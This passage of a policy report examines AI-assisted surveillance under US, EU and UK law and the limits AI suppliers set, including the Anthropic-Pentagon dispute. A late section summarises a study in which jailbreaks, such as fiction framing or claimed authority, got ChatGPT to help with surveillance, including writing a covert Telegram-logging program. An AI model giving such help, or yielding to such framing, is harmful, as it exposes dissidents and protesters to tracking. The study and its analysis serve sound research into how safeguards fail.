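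This argument applies most strongly to the special rules for Americans. The general standard would probably still apply, because a typed question is arguably a set of "terms", and looking for protest organisers is not by itself a foreign intelligence purpose. But nobody would have to approve the question in advance, and an auditor checking the log of Americans' names would not find it. Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, goes further, arguing that an agent could avoid the logging rules altogether by typing a prompt instead of a query.

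An agency could close much of this gap with software that records every American whose messages the model opens and withholds the model's answer until a supervisor approves it. This might produce a better record than today's logs, which show what an analyst typed but not necessarily whom the analyst read about. The law does not clearly require such software.

### The FBI's record

The FBI broke the rules on a large scale even when its staff had to type in names. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread". The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for protesters from across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms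 had sufficient ties to foreign influence. At the peak, in late 2020 and early 2021, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to the wiki article *FBI Section 702 query violations*.

Some of the trouble came from FBI software, which searched Section 702 data unless the user opted out. In the summer of 2021 the bureau made users opt in instead, and its searches for Americans fell from about 3.17 million in the first half of the year to 223,000 in the second. In April 2024 Congress wrote the opt-in rule into law, along with the requirement for advance approval. It also required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American.

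The FBI reported 119,383 search terms for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. In the first year under the new law, auditors found that 98.66% of the searches complied with the rules. At that rate, about 100 of the 2025 searches would have broken them. Searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and others the FBI classes as sensitive rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

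Officials told PCLOB's staff that some of the decline might be harmful, because paperwork and fear of discipline may discourage agents from making legitimate searches.

### Filter tools and a secret ruling

The 2024 figures leave out an unknown number of searches. Since 2014 the FBI had used a "participants filter", which let someone who had run a query pick a person from a drop-down list and see only that person's communications with targets. The FBI did not treat this as another query, so it recorded no justification, approval or search term. The Justice Department found the filter in August 2024, decided in February 2025 that using it counted as a query, and had the FBI switch it off. The FBI later brought back a version that records each use.

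PCLOB's staff thought the risk to privacy had been minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages that the first query had already returned. The Justice Department also thought most of the searches would have met the standard. The Brennan Center replies that nobody can know what abuses occurred, because nobody audited the searches. The staff's argument overlooks practical obscurity, because one American's emails are much easier to read once a filter has separated them from thousands of others.

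On 17 March 2026, the surveillance court approved another year of collection but reportedly found that the FBI was using a second filter tool without following the rules, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The court told the agencies to "re-engineer" the tools, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. CyberScoop reports that the Justice Department is appealing.

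The government's 180-day deadline for publishing the ruling passed on 13 September. The ruling was still secret in late October, when Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of hiding misconduct. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff say that withholding the ruling is illegal.

When the Justice Department examined the first filter, it looked at what the software retrieved as well as what the user had typed. The same reasoning would probably cover an AI search that picks out an American whom nobody named. But if the government wins a narrower definition on appeal, agencies could argue that a language model is only sorting data they have already retrieved.

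### The case for Section 702 and against a warrant rule

The government has a strong case for the Section 702 programme. Section 702 information from the NSA appeared in 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board credit the programme with helping to stop an attack on a concert in Europe and bring home American hostages.

The board has also argued that Section 702 would be a poor tool for suppressing dissent, because it doesn't collect everything that any American writes. A protest organiser in Columbus who writes only to other Americans should not be in the data, and the FBI can search the messages of only about 3% of the targets. These limits make the protest example less alarming for Section 702, but they would not help an organiser with relatives abroad whom the NSA had targeted, and they do not apply to data that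 agencies buy.

Klein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there had not been "one documented case of intentional abuse" in nearly two decades. Even if that is true, a mistaken search can expose private messages as fully as a malicious one. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, acknowledged that the FBI's rate of violations seemed to have fallen, but stressed that the rate left out searches made with the filter.

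Opponents of a warrant rule say that agents often search the data at the start of an inquiry, before they have the evidence a judge would require. PCLOB's staff describe a 2023 case in which an American had picked out infrastructure sites to attack. The FBI searched for the suspect's communications and stopped the plot less than a month after first identifying him or her. Agents also search for the communications of people who are not suspected of anything but may be victims of foreign hackers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a warrant rule would make intelligence collection more difficult, "if not impossible".

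Agencies could still collect and read foreigners' messages without a warrant, so "impossible" is an exaggeration. In 2023 PCLOB found that agencies had not shown that searches for Americans were nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). PCLOB's 2026 report is more favourable to these searches, but it is a staff report that the full board never voted on. President Trump had removed the board's Democratic members in January 2025.

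The courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that collecting the data and searching it for information about an American are separate events under the Fourth Amendment. In 2025 a district court applied that ruling and held that such a search requires a warrant. It compared the data to a phone that police have lawfully seized but still need a warrant to search. The surveillance court has taken the opposite view.

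### The fight over renewal

In 2024 a proposal for a warrant rule failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, The Record reported. In April 2026 the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal without a warrant rule, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The bill, which would also have banned a digital dollar, did not become law. Congress then passed a 45-day extension, which Wyden supported after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to press for publication of the March ruling.

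That extension ran out on 12 June. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and many Democrats then refused to renew the agencies' surveillance powers. Collection continues under the March certification until 17 March 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, remarks that since the lapse "the sky has not yet fallen". That is little evidence of how much the country needs Section 702, because the agencies never had to stop using it.

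Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew the law before then because he expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms and told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that real reform has never felt so close. Ball (2026) reports in *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* that the White House and Republican leaders want to put the renewal into a year-end package with government funding and the defence bill. The renewal would last at least 18 months.

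### Reform bills and national-security AI policy

The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a warrant or a similar court order to search Section 702 data for an American, with exceptions for emergencies. In April, Himes proposed an amendment with a weaker requirement. The FBI could search without a judge's approval but would usually need a court order to see the results, so the court would not have to review searches that found nothing.

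Supporters and critics disagree about whether a warrant rule would restrain language models. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Government Surveillance Reform Act would prevent abuse through AI analysis. Restore the Fourth says prompts would escape every warrant rule that Congress has considered. Much depends on when the rule applies. A search by meaning could avoid a rule that applies when someone types an American's name. It would be covered by a rule that applies when the agency gains access to an American's messages, if the law counts processing by a model as access.

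The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. It would do more to protect people from future purchases than from new ways of analysing data that agencies already hold.

The executive branch could also write rules for how agencies use AI. A framework issued with President Biden's national-security AI memorandum of October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It also required risk assessments for the most consequential uses. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in June 2026, and the new framework it promised had not appeared by late July. Just Security points out that even Biden's framework did not address how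 language models weaken minimisation rules. Faiza Patel wants Congress to make agencies show that their rules on retention, masking and searching still work when they use these models.

### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act leaves out most of this problem. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or CCTV, and predicting solely from someone's profile or personality that they will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as terrorist threats and missing people.

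The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer someone's political opinions from biometric data such as their face. The ban does not cover a language model that infers those opinions from messages, which works better than using biometric data. A separate EU law lets police process data that reveal political opinions only when strictly necessary. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply to an intelligence service searching intercepted messages.

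The European Court of Human Rights can review national security surveillance in 46 countries, including Britain. In *Big Brother Watch*, it reasoned that bulk interception intrudes more on privacy as it moves from collecting messages to selecting, reading and using them. It faulted Britain's old system partly because analysts could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval. Like the American rules, a requirement for such approval depends on a search term linked to a person. But a court that followed the broader reasoning about intrusion could find that a model reading everyone's messages intrudes on everyone's privacy, even if no officer sees most of them.

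Britain requires a targeted warrant to select the messages of someone in the country, which is close to what American reformers want. But this rule applies when the search criteria refer to a person known to be in the country and the aim is to find their messages. A question about who is planning a protest refers to nobody in particular, so it might not require a targeted warrant. The general tests of necessity and proportionality would still apply, and judicial commissioners and inspectors could object.

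British oversight has also missed serious failures. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, ruled that MI5 had for years unlawfully kept personal data in systems without proper controls on deletion. The Home Office had not made adequate inquiries, and ministers had kept approving warrants. In 2024 Parliament loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly to make it easier for the intelligence services to train AI on them.

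## Limits set by the companies that supply AI

Most agencies buy AI models and cloud storage from private companies, which can restrict how customers use them. A supplier can ban a use in its contract, watch for forbidden uses and close the accounts involved, or train the model to refuse certain requests. In 2026 the US government punished a supplier for insisting on a contractual ban on mass domestic surveillance.

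### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

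In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

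Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats were contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that the law let him restrict only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

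In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Just Security lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company brought two cases, and they have gone in opposite directions.

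| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law that Hegseth used | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Other measures | Blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
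| Next step | Government expected to fight the ruling | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust a company so hostile in the press. Lin did not believe that officials really feared sabotage, partly because they kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and told it "we are very close here".

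In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

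That fear is about refusals trained into the model, whereas the ban on mass surveillance was only a promise in a contract. Lin's order describes one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, a military customer could reasonably worry that a company that strongly objects to some use would train its next model to refuse it.

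The dispute isn't over. The government had already appealed Lin's temporary order from March, according to a court filing by Anthropic (2026). In the Washington case, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

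Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the Pentagon won't have to accept its ban. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. She also left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). The litigation is about how severely the government may punish a company for refusing, beyond switching to another vendor.

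### Who should decide

The Pentagon's chief technology officer says a contractual ban is unnecessary because the law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's supporters add that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses what it buys. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business. But it says that if the company keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system, commanders can't be sure the system will work when they need it.

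Anthropic replies that the law has not caught up with AI. Amodei's main example is that agencies buy data about Americans without a warrant, and AI can now combine that data into a profile of anyone. In an email to the Pentagon, the company added that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Pentagon doesn't count purchased data as mass domestic surveillance, so it can call such surveillance illegal and still do much of what worries Amodei. But if the Pentagon had no wish to conduct mass surveillance, Anthropic's clause would have restricted it little. The Pentagon's better argument is that the clause would let a vendor dispute the meaning of "mass surveillance" during an operation. Stanciuc reports that the two sides did disagree about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation,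 although Amodei says Anthropic never objected to any particular operation.

The democratic argument has some merit too. Nobody elected Amodei, and another chief executive might use the same power to block something that voters want. But Congress has neither authorised nor prohibited AI analysis of purchased data, so "any lawful use" leaves the decision to officials whose work is mostly secret.

Anthropic's own ban also has gaps. The company supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and as Just Security notes, the government does not count foreign intelligence programmes as mass domestic surveillance even when they also collect Americans' messages. The ban does not protect foreigners, and it would not clearly stop an analyst from using Claude to search the messages collected under Section 702.

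Anthropic would also probably have learned of a violation only if somebody told it. Lin found that the company had no technical way to enforce the ban and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version of Claude assigned risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the software that produced them could not block anything.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon bans mass domestic surveillance. The terms it published in early March let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. After criticism of the first version, OpenAI added wording that covers the use of commercially acquired personal data.

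As written, OpenAI's clause is close to Anthropic's ban, and it directly addresses the purchases that Amodei objected to. But it covers only intentional surveillance, which may leave out Americans' data that an agency picks up while targeting foreigners. The clause also has to be read consistently with existing law, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing the law allows. Just Security argues that assurances like OpenAI's leave the main question open, because they don't settle what counts as mass domestic surveillance.

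### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft has withdrawn some services from a government customer. Its terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country, which is broader than Anthropic's ban. In May 2025, after an internal review, Microsoft said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. In August, reporters revealed that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 kept its archive of Palestinian calls on Azure. Microsoft opened another review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the military's cloud storage and AI services.

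Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not looked at the customer's content. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* reports that Microsoft's evidence included the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and the amount of Azure storage it used in the Netherlands. Microsoft could therefore see that the ministry was storing a huge amount of data, but without opening the files, it needed leaked documents and intelligence sources to tell whether they held phone calls or satellite pictures.

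The cut-off did not destroy the archive. Israeli military officials told local news outlets that Unit 8200 had expected it, backed up the data first, and suffered no damage to its operations (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). The officials had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but their account fits reports that the recordings left the Netherlands within days of the first article and that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud.

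Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that companies may have to act as a check because courts tend to defer to security agencies. But he warns that if companies cut off governments often, agencies may stop relying on them, especially on foreign companies. This gives a company that wants to keep its influence a reason to use it rarely.

### Closing accounts

A company that runs a chatbot can see much more than a cloud provider, because it processes what its users write. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that the tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass the results to Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. In October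 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned more accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. Their users had asked ChatGPT for proposals for monitoring social media.

The bans could stop the developers from using ChatGPT to fix their code, but OpenAI had no way to switch off the tool itself. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the tool seemed to run on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta.

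Monitoring has another drawback, because the company has to analyse its users' conversations to find those that break its rules. Monitoring also works badly for classified work, where the customer has good reasons to keep its prompts from the supplier.

### How ChatGPT answers surveillance requests

Training a model to refuse certain requests works even when the company isn't monitoring how the model is used. It is as effective on a classified network as on a public website, provided the model recognises what the user is trying to do.

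Hussain's October 2026 study tested this with 110 requests to ChatGPT, in seven categories that included tracking individuals, writing surveillance software and inferring private traits. Half were plain requests and half were jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past the model's refusals, for example by presenting it as fiction or claiming official authority. The researchers used the free public website without logging in, between March and May 2026, and judged every answer by hand.

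ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreak requests (73%). When the researchers added a short jailbreak phrase to the 22 plain requests that had failed, eight of them succeeded. In response to one plain request, ChatGPT wrote a program to silently log a Telegram group's messages, map who was connected to whom and rank the ten most influential accounts. When asked about suppressing protests, it declined to help identify or profile dissidents, but then described how a surveillance system would find organisers and forecast demonstrations.

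These percentages don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The researchers revised their prompts after seeing what worked, and ran each final version only once. Some requests also had ordinary uses, such as designing a security camera system. ChatGPT assisted most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with requests involving disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). Hussain does not report whether the software worked or whether the answers went beyond what a competent engineer already knows.

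The study still shows that refusals are unreliable, and better training would only partly fix this because users can lie about who they are and why they are asking. The same program that ranks the members of a Telegram group could help a researcher studying extremists or a police force looking for protest organisers.

### Changing supplier

An agency that dislikes one company's limits can go to another, as the Pentagon did. Suppose nine companies could supply a government, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance. The chance that all nine would refuse is about 39% (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Real companies influence one another, so if a government costs one of them billions of dollars, as Anthropic says happened to it, the others may become less willing to refuse.

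However, changing suppliers takes time. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, even while calling the company a security risk. A dispute can also inform the public. Few people outside the Pentagon would have known about its demand for "any lawful use" if every company had quietly accepted it.

An agency can avoid all three kinds of limit by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. The licence may forbid surveillance, but the developer would struggle to detect a breach, let alone enforce the licence against a foreign intelligence service. The agency can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

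In late 2026 the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters for transcribing, translating and sorting messages, because cheaper and older models can already do these tasks. In Wen and Li's tests, open-weight models were also among the best at identifying people. The gap could matter more for breaking into phones, because phone makers with access to the best closed models would have a few months to find and fix flaws before an agency with an open-weight model could exploit them.
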